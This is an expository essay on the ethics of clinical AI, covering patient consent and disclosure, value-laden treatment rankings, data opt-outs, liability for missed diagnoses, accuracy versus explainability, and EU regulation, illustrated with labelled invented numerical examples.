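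*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk* (Madison Coots and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to race in risk scores for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Leaving race out made the predictions less accurate for some groups, but the loss in clinical benefit was small because most patients get the same decision either way, and those who don't are close to the threshold.

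With a 10% threshold, treating someone whose true risk is 9% loses about 0.011 of the value of a true alert (0.09 − 0.91/9 = −0.011). Treating someone at 20% gains 0.111 (0.20 − 0.80/9), ten times as much. A hospital could therefore decide whether avoiding the use of race is worth a small loss of accuracy, knowing roughly how much benefit would be lost.

The same reasoning is less comforting when patients compete for a liver. If an error swaps two patients with almost equal scores, the total benefit barely changes and a utilitarian would see little to regret, even though the error may be fatal for the patient who drops to second place.

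## Must patients be told and asked?

A patient who joins the UK's liver transplant list must agree to the transplant but cannot choose how the software ranks them. Many clinical tools divide control similarly. Suppose software ranks the treatment options for a woman with breast cancer, and her oncologist recommends the top one, chemotherapy. The oncologist needs her consent to the treatment. It is less clear whether the oncologist must also tell her that software ranked the options, whether she may insist on a recommendation made without it, and whether the hospital needs her permission to train the next version on her records. People often call all of this "consent", but a hospital can require her agreement to chemotherapy without requiring the other three.

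### Mill's case for asking

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known utilitarian argument for letting people run their own lives. In *On Liberty* (1859) he held that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. He based this on utility, not natural rights, arguing that people know and care more about their own lives than anyone else does, so outsiders who overrule them will usually get it wrong. He also thought that making one's own choices is part of a good life.

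Mill gives the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. An officer may pull him back if there is no time to warn him, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the officer should warn him and let him decide, since nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough. Most medical decisions resemble the risky bridge. A model may estimate the risk of dying in an operation at 8%, but only the patient knows whether walking without pain is worth that risk.

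Trust is another utilitarian reason for openness. Patients who suspect that doctors hide things may hold back information or stay away, and their care suffers.

These reasons do not apply in some cases. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2020) asks whether a doctor must mention using software that searches health records for people at high risk of HIV, when its result is part of the reason the doctor recommends a preventive drug.

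Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 of 1,000 such patients accept the drug if the doctor mentions the software, and 600 if the doctor doesn't. If the patients find out later, 150 of the 600 stop taking it. If the probability of discovery is *q*, silence leaves 600 − 150*q* people on the drug on average, which is more than 500 whenever *q* is below two-thirds. The patients still know what the drug does and can refuse it, so their consent to treatment is intact. If nothing else matters, an act utilitarian would not mention the software.

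A rule utilitarian would consider what happens when clinics generally don't tell patients about the AI tools they use. If a clinic keeps quiet about ten tools, each with a 20% chance of discovery, the chance that at least one is discovered is 89%, and a single scandal could damage trust in all ten. This is a good practical argument for openness, but it still makes the case for honesty depend on the chance of discovery.

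People who see rights as side constraints, a view Robert Nozick made famous in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), think it is wrong to operate on a competent adult who has refused, even if the operation would save her life. But this view does not settle which facts a patient has a right to know, and a right to refuse surgery does not obviously include a right to hear about every program the surgeon consulted.

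### Telling a patient that death is near

Disclosure is harder when software predicts a patient's death. In *Breaking bad news in the era of artificial intelligence and algorithmic medicine*, Post, Badea and colleagues (2022) used Bentham's calculus to ask whether a doctor should tell a patient that they are almost certain to die soon. They scored each part of the calculus from −1 (pain) to +1 (pleasure).

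| Variable | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.9 | Few experiences are more distressing |
| Duration | 0 | Distress and the value of knowing the truth both last until death |
| Certainty | 0 or below | Pain is likelier than relief |
| Propinquity | 0 or below | Pain comes soon, and any relief comes later |
| Fecundity and purity | −1 | Pain tends to lead to more pain |
| Extent | +1, multiplied by the number of people affected | Relatives grieve less after an expected death |

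None of the scores for the patient is positive. Post and colleagues conclude that telling the patient is justified because it benefits everyone else. They cite studies in which people grieved longer and more intensely after an unexpected death.

The conclusion is probably right, but the method does not support it well. In Bentham's calculus, the intensity, duration and probability of a pain should be multiplied rather than added, since a pain with zero duration would be no pain at all. Post and colleagues call their scale mainly illustrative and acknowledge that putting numbers on the calculus has proved very difficult.

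Post and colleagues compare telling with not telling for relatives, but for the patient they mostly count the pain of hearing the news. Yet they expect that a patient who isn't told will probably become bewildered and anxious as the illness gets worse, and will lose trust in the doctor. Counting that distress might make telling better for the patient too. Without it, the calculation gives a doctor no reason to tell a dying patient who has no family. They accept that their conclusion is open to challenge in such cases, but think such cases are uncommon. They also insist that minimising the dying person's suffering must always come first, which they impose on the calculation rather than derive from it.

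Post and colleagues assume that death is nearly certain, so they leave out the main difficulty with an algorithm's forecast, which is that it may be wrong. The threshold formula accounts for this possibility. Suppose telling someone who will die within a month does 4 units of good for the patient and family, and telling someone who will survive does 6 units of harm. The doctor should then tell patients whose risk of dying within a month is above 6/(6 + 4), or 60%. Someone with young children and no will might want to know at 20%, and someone else might never want to know. Post and colleagues suggest considering each person's preferences before anyone predicts the time of death. This seems the best part of their proposal, because a doctor who asks first has to guess much less.

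### One ranking for every patient

*Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) describes how IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments. The software took details such as age, cancer stage and test results from the patient's record, and the doctor checked them. It then listed treatments in green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). Oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it, and it ranked the options by "disease-free survival", roughly how long patients live without the cancer coming back.

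In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued that a tool like Watson could bring back paternalism. Doctors once decided what was best for patients, but medicine has moved over decades towards shared decisions, in which the right treatment depends partly on what the patient values. Watson applied one value to everybody. A patient who cared more about feeling well than about living longer could say so, but only in response to a list Watson had already ranked. The colours also made the ranking look like a medical finding, so doctor and patient might not notice that it contained a value judgment.

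Ezio Di Nucci replied that advice and decisions are different tasks. In an interview with DataEthics.eu, he said that respect for autonomy requires doctors to involve patients in decisions but not in producing evidence-based advice. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Hatherley (2024) adds that textbooks contain value judgments too. One insulin-dosing program aims for tight control of blood sugar, which increases the risk of dangerously low levels, and a textbook could recommend the same. Hatherley thinks the threat to autonomy is negligible if the doctor knows which values the software contains and discusses the options properly with the patient.

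That condition is demanding because a busy doctor may not know what a green label stands for. In their 2020 chapter, Di Nucci and colleagues accept much of McDougall's worry. They argue that IBM, by choosing disease-free survival, turned one side of a contested question into the default. They also suspect that companies prefer goals that are easy to measure.

Tests of Watson mostly measured how often it agreed with doctors. In an Indian study, its advice matched the experts' in 96% of lung cancer cases and 81% of colon cancer cases, and a Thai study found 83% agreement overall. But both studies counted a match if the doctors' choice was in either the green or the amber group, and South Korean studies found only about 40% agreement. None of these figures measures whether patients got the treatment that suited them. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*,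 suggest that researchers check how well patients' choices fit their own values, a more useful test borrowed from research on patient decision aids.

McDougall's remedy was "value-flexible" design, which lets each patient's values shape the ranking of treatments. In an invented example, intensive chemotherapy gives a patient 30 months of life, 12 of them with severe side effects. A milder course gives 24 months, 3 of them with severe side effects. The ranking depends on how much the patient values a month with severe side effects compared with a month without them.

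| Value of a month with severe side effects | Intensive course | Milder course | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (only length of life counts) | 18 + 12 = 30 | 21 + 3 = 24 | Intensive |
| 0.5 | 18 + 6 = 24 | 21 + 1.5 = 22.5 | Intensive |
| 0.2 | 18 + 2.4 = 20.4 | 21 + 0.6 = 21.6 | Milder |

The ranking changes when a month with severe side effects is worth one-third of a good month. Patients don't need to give an exact weight, which few could do. The software can display the threshold, and the doctor can ask whether twelve months with severe side effects would be worth more or less than four good months. If the patient answers "far less", the milder course is better for them, and a more precise weight wouldn't change that.

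As with alert thresholds, a utilitarian would want patients to set the weights when they bear most of the consequences. But a patient waiting for a liver cannot set the weights that determine who gets it. Patients may also change their minds as the illness develops, so the doctor would have to ask again.

Conversation can serve some of the same purposes without new software. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, Macri and Roberts (2023) offer doctors a five-part guide. The doctor finds out what matters to the patient before the two of them review the options together, with and without AI. Macri and Roberts leave it to later research to test whether the guide improves decisions.

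### Does the doctor have to mention the software?

Hatherley argues that doctors have no general duty to tell patients that they used a machine-learning tool for advice, and answers four arguments for such a duty.

| Argument for telling patients | Hatherley's reply |
|---|---|
| The tools carry risks, such as bias and errors in new settings | Hospitals should fix or drop a risky tool, and doctors do not warn patients about their own biases |
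| Patients need to know in order to refuse | A right to refuse any use of AI is too broad |
| The information could change a patient's decision | Doctors don't list everything that shaped their advice, and some reactions are unreasonable |
| Hidden values and opaque reasoning threaten autonomy | Telling patients about an opaque tool does not make it any clearer |

Hatherley also thinks a duty to disclose could make patients less safe, because a hospital that had told patients about a poor tool might claim it had done its part and so avoid responsibility for using it. This fear is realistic, given how hospitals already use forms. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* describes "front-door consent", in which a clinic requires patients to accept a long document, which they rarely read or understand, before it will treat them.

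The argument about changing a patient's decision matters most in American law, which requires doctors to disclose what is "material" to a reasonable patient's choice. Hatherley says that avoiding algorithms that outperform people is irrational, so a reasonable patient would not change course on learning that one was used. But that depends on how accurate the tool is. Most of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts were false, so a patient could reasonably ask for a second look before starting treatment based on one.

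Hatherley also points out that patients' wishes cannot settle what doctors must reveal, because in a homophobic society many patients might want to know whether their doctor was gay. *Materiality and practicality* (2024), a published reply, agrees that doctors should not have to volunteer that they use AI, but disputes Hatherley's answers on materiality. It adds that in a democracy, a majority's wish for disclosure might be reason enough to require it. Hatherley's example shows why that principle needs a limit. A utilitarian would weigh the distress of patients who feel deceived against the harm that disclosure does to others, which is serious when it reveals that a doctor is gay and slight when it reveals the use of software.

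Many people are uneasy about AI in their care. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 American adults in late 2022, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI. In a 2023 survey of about 2,000 American adults that Paige Nong and Jodyn Platt published in 2025, roughly two-thirds had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. Macri and Roberts report from earlier research that patients want AI to support doctors, not replace them, and want a specialist to confirm a diagnosis that AI makes from a scan. Hatherley wrote that there was no evidence that people are averse to doctors who use algorithms, as opposed to the algorithms themselves. The Pew result is some evidence that they are, although people who report discomfort in a survey may still accept treatment.

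DataEthics.eu's *Do patients need to know when AI is part of their treatment* argues for telling patients when the decision is serious. It says that secrecy may breed distrust of the whole health system, and that openness could reduce misplaced distrust of tools that work well. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, which draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, proposes that doctors treat patients as "fellow workers" in interpreting a tool's output. There is a good utilitarian reason for this disclosure as well as a Kantian one, because patients can catch mistakes. For example, a patient who learns that the software took account of a blood thinner can point out that she stopped taking it in March.

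Telling every patient about every AI tool would take time and could do harm. In *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, Mello, Char and Xu (2025) note that doctors don't usually discuss older aids, such as automatic readings of heart tracings, even though these affect treatment. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, they warn that disclosing every tool could overwhelm patients and erode trust. At Penda's clinics in Kenya, one minute of explanation at each of 400,000 visits would take about 6,700 hours a year, close to the working time of four clinicians.

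American courts have decided few cases on the question. The legal scholar Sara Gerke says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that current consent law does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases, though there are exceptions. She favours "proportionate transparency".

A utilitarian version of that policy would depend on what the patient could do with the information. A sepsis patient who needs antibiotics within the hour gains little from an explanation of neural networks. A woman choosing between two cancer treatments can ask what the software was designed to maximise and whether her doctor agrees with it. The hospital can publish a list of all its tools, with their alert thresholds and error rates. This costs almost nothing per patient and lets journalists and patient groups look for problems that no individual would notice. If a patient asks directly, the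 doctor should answer honestly.

### Refusing the software

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients have a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. Hatherley distinguishes two versions of this right. The weak version covers care planned entirely by AI. European data protection law already gives people some protection against significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The strong version covers any use of AI, including advice to a doctor who makes the final decision.

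Ploug and Holm base the right on people's "rational concerns about the future". A patient might fear that a few companies will come to control diagnosis, or that AI will take over important institutions, and might not want to contribute to that. The concern does not have to be about the patient's own treatment, but it needs a consistent explanation that fits the scientific evidence and the judgment of informed people.

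Hatherley objects that this would justify refusing far too much. Many people have had rational concerns about managed care, the American system in which insurers control costs partly by limiting treatment, but nobody thinks these concerns entitle each patient to opt out of it. Hospitals would also have to keep a second set of equipment without AI, since AI is increasingly part of scanners and other machines. Ploug and Holm allow that patients in such cases might only be able to demand less use of AI. Hatherley thinks this concession badly weakens the principle.

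For a utilitarian, whether patients must be told and asked depends largely on how much their refusals would burden the service and other patients. In an invented example, a breast-screening service reads 50,000 scans a year and has replaced one of its two human readers with AI. If 2% of women ask for a second human reader and each reading takes two minutes, the service needs about 33 extra hours a year, which is little work for the peace of mind it gives them. If 30% ask, it needs 500 hours, and other women may wait longer for their results. The service could offer the choice and review it if demand grew.

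Patients who refuse an AI tool should also hear what they may lose, as they would if they refused a drug. A patient who doesn't want a sepsis alert can reasonably expect the hospital to switch it off for them, but not to have a nurse check on them every hour instead.

### Can patients consent to advice that nobody can explain?

Many AI models are "black boxes", meaning that people cannot follow how the models reach their results. Critics say this undermines informed consent. A patient may ask why she has one diagnosis and not another, and the doctor may be able to say only that the computer produced it.

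Di Nucci and colleagues distinguish three causes of opacity. A company may keep its methods secret, doctors may lack the technical training to understand them, or the model's calculations may not correspond to any reasoning that people use. Hospitals can address the first two by refusing to buy secret software and by training their staff, but the third is hard to fix in principle. Di Nucci and colleagues think opacity matters especially for treatment recommendations. A biopsy can show whether a diagnosis of cancer was right, but often no test can show which treatment would have been best, so doctors need to examine the reasons for a recommendation.

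Consent has never required a full explanation of how a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and patients could consent to it because they knew roughly what it did and its risks. The same standard seems reasonable for a model's prediction. A patient deciding on surgery needs to know that about 8 in 100 people like her die, how reliable that figure is, and what the alternatives are. The reasons behind the prediction matter more when they could change her decision, for example if the model puts her at high risk mainly because of an old diagnosis that was wrong.

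In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025) propose judging AI tools by risk instead of by how well people can understand them. Low-risk tools would go into ordinary use with monitoring. Higher-risk ones would need closer human oversight, stronger evidence and approval from a research ethics committee. The hospital would decide separately whether patients have to consent to the tool. Their main example is Consent-GPT, a proposed language model that would talk to patients before surgery and seek their consent to the operation.

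Allen and colleagues calculate risk as follows:

risk = probability of harm × severity × uncertainty

Uncertainty is 1 divided by the assessors' confidence, which runs from 0 to 1. A 10% chance of a harm of size 5 has a risk of 0.5 at full confidence and 1.0 at half confidence, so poorly understood harms count for more, which is a sensible precaution. But Allen and colleagues give the same formula for expected benefits. Taken literally, it makes a benefit look larger the less anyone knows about it. A cautious hospital would have to reverse the uncertainty factor for benefits, and a strict utilitarian would leave the factor out and put the uncertainty into the probabilities.

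Opacity can also lead patients to reject correct advice, which a utilitarian would count against it. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time but patients accept only 60% of its unexplained recommendations, while a simpler model is right 85% of the time and patients accept 75%. If patients are equally likely to accept good and bad advice, they follow correct advice in 54% of cases with the first model and about 64% with the second.

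### Using patients' records

In 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave Google's AI company DeepMind access to the records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that warned clinicians about acute kidney injury. Two years later the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law, partly because it had not told patients enough about the use of their records. Most of them had no kidney injury and no reason to expect that their records would go to a technology company.

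Sharing a patient's records mostly benefits other people. Developers need large numbers of records, especially for rare diseases and small ethnic groups, and sharing one more does the patient no harm if it stays secure. But if it leaks, someone with HIV or a history of mental illness could lose a job or a relationship. Allen and colleagues add that asking for valid consent is difficult, because nobody can predict all the future uses of the data.

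Suppose a hospital uses a patient's record without permission to develop an AI tool, nothing leaks, and the patient never finds out. Someone who believes in a right to control personal information can still say the hospital wronged the patient. A utilitarian who equates welfare with pleasure can find no harm to that patient. One who equates welfare with satisfied preferences can count the patient's frustrated wish for privacy as a harm, though many patients' gains from a better tool could outweigh it.

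Hospitals can ask each patient to opt in, or use everyone's records except those of people who opt out. Opting in respects individual choice more fully, but many people never answer such requests, so a model may learn mostly from those with the time and confidence to reply. An opt-out system keeps more records but can also bias a model. Suppose that 2,000 people in a minority group of 10,000 have a disease, so the true risk is 20%. Because the disease carries a stigma, 40% of those who have it opt out, compared with 10% of the others. In the remaining records, the risk appears to be about 14%.

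| | With the disease | Without it | Apparent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| After opt-outs | 1,200 | 7,200 | 14% |

If the tool raises an alert at 15%, a typical member of this group will no longer trigger one. This harms patients who left their records in as much as those who withdrew them. The number of opt-outs matters less than who opts out. If a quarter of the patients in each column had opted out, the model would have had fewer records to learn from, but the apparent risk would still be 20%. A hospital can partly correct the error if it knows the group's true rate from anonymous totals, but it can't tell from those totals which members are at risk.

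England's experience suggests that abolishing the opt-out could backfire, though the idea might appeal to a utilitarian because each refusal can make the tool slightly worse for everyone else. In 2021 the government planned to collect GPs' records in a central database and gave the public only a few weeks' notice. More than a million people opted out of data sharing in about a month, and the government postponed the plan. Clear notice, secure systems that let researchers analyse records without taking copies away, and a ban on selling the data for advertising would probably have kept more of those records available.

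## Who answers for harm, and must the tool explain itself?

A 58-year-old woman goes to a British hospital with a two-month cough. Software checks her chest X-ray and reports no sign of cancer. The doctor looks at the image, agrees and sends her home. Eight months later, another hospital finds a lung tumour that was visible on the first X-ray, and by then it has spread.

In this invented case, the software caught 90% of cancers in the developer's tests. The hospital then bought a new X-ray machine. The software caught only 60% of cancers on the new machine's images, and nobody had checked its accuracy on them.

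### Why hold anyone to account?

A utilitarian holds people to account in order to change what happens next. If a hospital has to pay a patient harmed by its software, it will probably test the software the next time it buys a machine. Compensation also does some good directly, because the money is worth more to someone who can no longer work than to an insurer.

Critics of utilitarianism think a hospital owes a harmed patient an answer and compensation because of what has already happened to her, whatever the effects of providing them. Suppose the hospital has fixed the fault, and a full inquiry would take £20,000 of staff time and teach nobody anything new. A utilitarian would count the patient's peace of mind and the public's trust in favour of the inquiry, but might still decide that the money would do more good elsewhere. The critics think the hospital has no right to refuse her an inquiry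 for that reason.

Utilitarian reasoning can also justify blaming the wrong person. If publicly blaming the doctor would make hundreds of others more careful, an act utilitarian has a reason to blame her even if she did nothing wrong. A rule utilitarian can answer that staff stop reporting mistakes at hospitals that look for scapegoats. That is probably true, but the doctor could fairly complain that her innocence should matter for its own sake.

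In *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra finds that writers on AI use "accountability" to mean blame, good conduct in general, or redress. Separating these meanings is useful because a country can provide redress without blame. In Sweden and New Zealand, injured patients can get compensation without proving that a clinician was negligent.

### The doctor, the hospital and the developer

In an English negligence case, the court decides whether the doctor fell below the standard of care. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, doctors are not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. Expert witnesses usually judge this by following the doctor's medical reasoning, which is difficult if part of that reasoning was simply to accept the software's recommendation.

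Mishra suggests that experts could instead judge how sensibly the doctor used the tool's track record. Suppose 10% of patients like this woman have lung cancer, and the software correctly clears 90% of those who don't. Her risk after a clear result then depends on the share of cancers the software detects.

| Share of cancers caught | Calculation | Her risk after a clear result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (the published figure) | 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81) | 1.2% |
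| 60% (the true figure) | 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.81) | 4.7% |

If doctors at the hospital order a CT scan when the risk is above 3%, sending her home was reasonable given the published figure, but she should have had a scan because the true figure was above that threshold. The doctor reasoned correctly from an outdated number, and an expert witness could establish this without knowing how the software works. Mishra accepts that this standard is justified only if doctors who reason this way get results at least as good as before.

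The doctor also looked at the image herself, and if a careful doctor would have seen the tumour, she deserves some of the blame. But people look less carefully when they expect a machine to be right, and she may have had only a minute for the image. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zones" for people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

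*Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025) reports interviews with 40 clinicians, administrators and AI developers at one NHS trust in the West Midlands. Twenty-eight thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility for what happens to patients, and 23 thought developers or the institution should share it, so at least 11 held both views. One doctor, who signs the treatment orders, asked "how much of that blame falls on the developers?"

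An administrator said the trust logs every AI recommendation and whether staff follow it, but clinicians worried that the trust does not use these logs when it investigates serious incidents. The study included no patients, and junior staff may have held back in focus groups with their seniors. Kahraman, Aktas and colleagues (2024), in *Physicians' ethical concerns about artificial intelligence in medicine*, found similar uncertainty among 25 doctors in Turkey, only five of whom had used medical AI. A radiologist wondered whether the doctor, the hospital, the seller or the software company would answer for harm, while a general practitioner thought the doctor clearly would.

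Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases where an automated system does harm and nobody had enough control or knowledge to deserve the blame. Somebody could have tested the software on images from the new machine, so the woman's case only looks like a responsibility gap. Mishra separates gaps that better standards would close from gaps that remain even when everyone follows the best possible standards. For example, software that catches 90% of cancers will miss the other 10% no matter how well people do their jobs.

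Better software can increase the number of patients who are harmed with nobody to blame. Suppose a hospital misses 100 cancers a year, 60 of them through carelessness. With new software it misses 70, only 10 of them through carelessness. Thirty fewer patients are harmed, but the number with nobody to blame rises from 40 to 60. A utilitarian would take the software, and Mishra agrees that it would be backwards to give up better outcomes so that someone can be held responsible. A no-fault scheme could compensate all 70 patients, though it would not satisfy those who wanted somebody to admit a mistake.

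### Who could have prevented it most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should generally bear its cost. This rule fits utilitarianism because people who must pay for a harm have a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Suppose the hospital X-rays 100 people a year with a visible lung cancer. On the new machine, the software misses 40 of these cancers instead of 10, so the fault causes 30 extra misses a year. These are invented costs for three ways of preventing those extra misses.

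| Who acts | Precaution | Yearly cost to prevent | Missed cancers prevented | Cost for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | A second doctor reads all 20,000 images | £100,000 | 20 | £5,000 |
| Hospital | Tests the software whenever it changes machine | £10,000 | 27 | £370 |
| Developer | Software refuses images from untested machines | £2,000 | 30 | £67 |

The developer's precaution is the cheapest because the developer can program the check once and spread the cost across 50 hospitals. The check is easy to program because the image file normally records which machine produced it. On these figures the developer should pay, although the doctor made the final decision. In the NHS, the hospital trust normally pays damages for its doctors' negligence, but a doctor can still lose her reputation or face a professional inquiry.

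The rule needs some adjustment. If the developer pays for everything, the hospital has little reason to tell the developer that it has bought a new machine, so making the hospital pay a share may be better. Liability can also drive a useful product off the market. If the software prevents 200 missed cancers a year across all its hospitals but causes 30 other cancers to be missed, the developer might withdraw it, because it would face large claims for the 30 and earn nothing extra for the 200.

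The patient might even be the person who could have prevented the harm most easily. Suppose a leaflet told the woman to come back if she was still coughing after three weeks, and she didn't. A return visit would have taken an afternoon, so a strict version of the rule might leave her with the loss. A utilitarian can reply that people already have a strong reason to avoid dying of cancer, so refusing compensation would hardly change their behaviour. Someone who thinks the hospital owes her redress would say it should pay even if refusing did make other patients more careful.

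### Does an accurate tool need to explain itself?

One response to the missed cancer would be to demand software whose results can be explained. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors should care more about proof that a tool is accurate than about an explanation of its results. Lithium helps patients although no one knows quite why, as was true of aspirin in its early decades. Explanations can also mislead. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, based on a plausible theory that this would stop the disease returning. Trials later showed that smaller operations worked as well.

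If a black box catches 90 cancers in 100 and an explainable model catches 85, choosing the explainable one means missing five more. London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is good evidence that the preference benefits patients in some other way. This is close to a utilitarian argument, because on this view the value of an explanation depends on what it does for patients.

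In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply to London that accuracy helps patients only through what doctors do with it. They cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas, and did not need it to be very accurate because they would examine those areas anyway. Doctors may also ignore a tool they cannot understand, so a less accurate model that they do understand could save more lives. Hatherley and colleagues also doubt that explainable models must always be less accurate. They accept London's aim of better health but dispute the means, so trials could largely settle the disagreement.

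Another reply, in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), is that drugs are a poor comparison. Hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because someone has to understand how a complex machine can go wrong. This seems right, but understanding how a tool tends to fail is different from having a reason for each result.

Whether an explanation or a test reveals a fault depends on the kind of fault. Researchers spotted the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma because they could see that a simpler model, trained on the same records, treated asthma as lowering the risk. Accuracy tests on those records would not have caught it. In the case of the missed lung cancer, testing the software on images from the new machine would have exposed the fault, but an explanation might not have. Many imaging tools explain a result by highlighting the area that influenced it, and when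 the software finds nothing, there may be nothing useful to highlight.

Such highlighting is a "post hoc" explanation, which a second program produces after the model has answered. Hatherley and colleagues object that it only approximates what the model did, and that showing which part of a scan mattered gives a doctor who disagrees little reason to change her mind. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues in reply that even approximations can make doctors and software more accurate together and help doctors justify their decisions. A hospital could test this by giving the explanations to half its doctors and comparing their decisions with those of the other half.

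Sometimes people disagree about the reason for a decision, as in disputes over whether a treatment is futile or just too expensive. Prince and colleagues warn that a black box may be poorly suited to such disputes, though they consider whether greater accuracy might make up for it.

### What the citizens' juries chose

Two citizens' juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, considered the trade-off between accuracy and explainability in February 2019. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population, and spent five days hearing experts and discussing the question. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that the jurors chose between three systems in four situations.

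| Votes out of 36 | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney matching | Job recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 had said they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as the technology improved. Their votes are therefore fairly strong evidence that people will accept an unexplained result in return for better care. Doctors may feel differently. Van der Veer and colleagues mention a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but it didn't ask them to give up any accuracy for it.

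The organisers invented the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, and real tools may not force people to choose. The witnesses also differed, with a kidney patient and a stroke support worker in the healthcare sessions and people who would use the systems, such as recruiters, in the others. A larger body of survey research, *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), found a similar preference for accuracy when people had to choose.

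The jurors worried about accountability. One asked who would be responsible for a fatal misdiagnosis, and another said that patients would have "no recourse when something goes wrong". On kidney matching, someone said, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." That fits the patient who gets the kidney, but a patient who doesn't get one has more reason to want an explanation.

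### A liver patient with no appeal

In *"Just" accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) accept that accuracy matters most for getting the greatest benefit from scarce organs. Their main objection to London is that a fair procedure must also let people check for bias, see the reasons for a decision and hold someone responsible for it. An opaque ranking troubles them more when patients ranked low may die than when everyone on the list will eventually be treated.

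The main example is liver allocation. The formula behind the UK's Transplant Benefit Score is simple enough for experts to work out how much each fact about the patient and donor counts. They could not do this with a neural network, which might also pick up a patient's occupation or ethnicity indirectly from clinical data.

The UK scheme also shows the limits of explanation. Researchers could expose the problems with age and cancer, but a patient with a low score had no way to appeal. The 2025 review proposed adding one. An explanation is most useful to patients if they can act on it, such as by pointing out that a blood result is wrong or that the formula misses something about their illness.

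A utilitarian can support appeals on these grounds. Suppose 60 patients a year appeal, each hearing takes two hours, and six hearings reveal an error that would have sent a liver to someone who would gain three fewer years of life from it. The hearings would add 18 years of life for 120 hours' work. If no appeal ever succeeded, the utilitarian case would rest on reassurance and trust, which might not justify the time. Rueda and colleagues could still defend the hearings, because a patient who may die because of a decision has a claim to know the basis for it.

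### Approving a tool that nobody can explain

Allen and colleagues proposed a risk-based procedure in 2025. A hospital first asks whether there is good scientific reason to expect the tool to work. It then looks for practical obstacles, such as equipment that differs from what was used to collect the training data, and weighs the likely harms and benefits. The hospital may go ahead if experts reasonably disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risks, but should not if they agree that the tool isn't worth the risk.

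Allen and colleagues give no numerical cut-offs between their risk categories, but they illustrate them with examples. They put AI for liver allocation above the lowest-risk category, so it would need the stricter checks. Diagnostic imaging is among their lowest-risk examples, so the chest X-ray software could go straight into ordinary use.

This looks too relaxed for a tool that can miss a cancer. The check on equipment would have caught the woman's problem only if the hospital had repeated it after buying the new machine. Allen and colleagues call for regular reviews, but a hospital may not think of a new X-ray machine as a change to its software. They also recognise that legal responsibility for harm can be unclear, but their procedure doesn't assign it.

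### The law in late 2026

EU law allows a medical device onto the market only if its risks are acceptable when weighed against its benefits to patients. This benefit–risk test is the part of the law closest to utilitarianism, although it is less demanding. A manufacturer has to reduce risks as far as possible, but does not have to show that the device is the best use of the money for patients.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, automatic logs, human oversight and accuracy. Lawmakers confirmed in May 2026 that these duties cover AI medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Machinery received an exemption from the Act's direct requirements, but medical devices received no similar exemption, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*.

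The duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, the start date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, and from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The law firm Freshfields says the original timetable was difficult partly because the technical standards that developers need to show compliance would not be ready in time.

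The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. This right covers emergency triage systems, for example, but not diagnostic software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. The woman with the missed cancer would therefore not have this right even in an EU country. The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, where the medicines regulator treats such software as a medical device.

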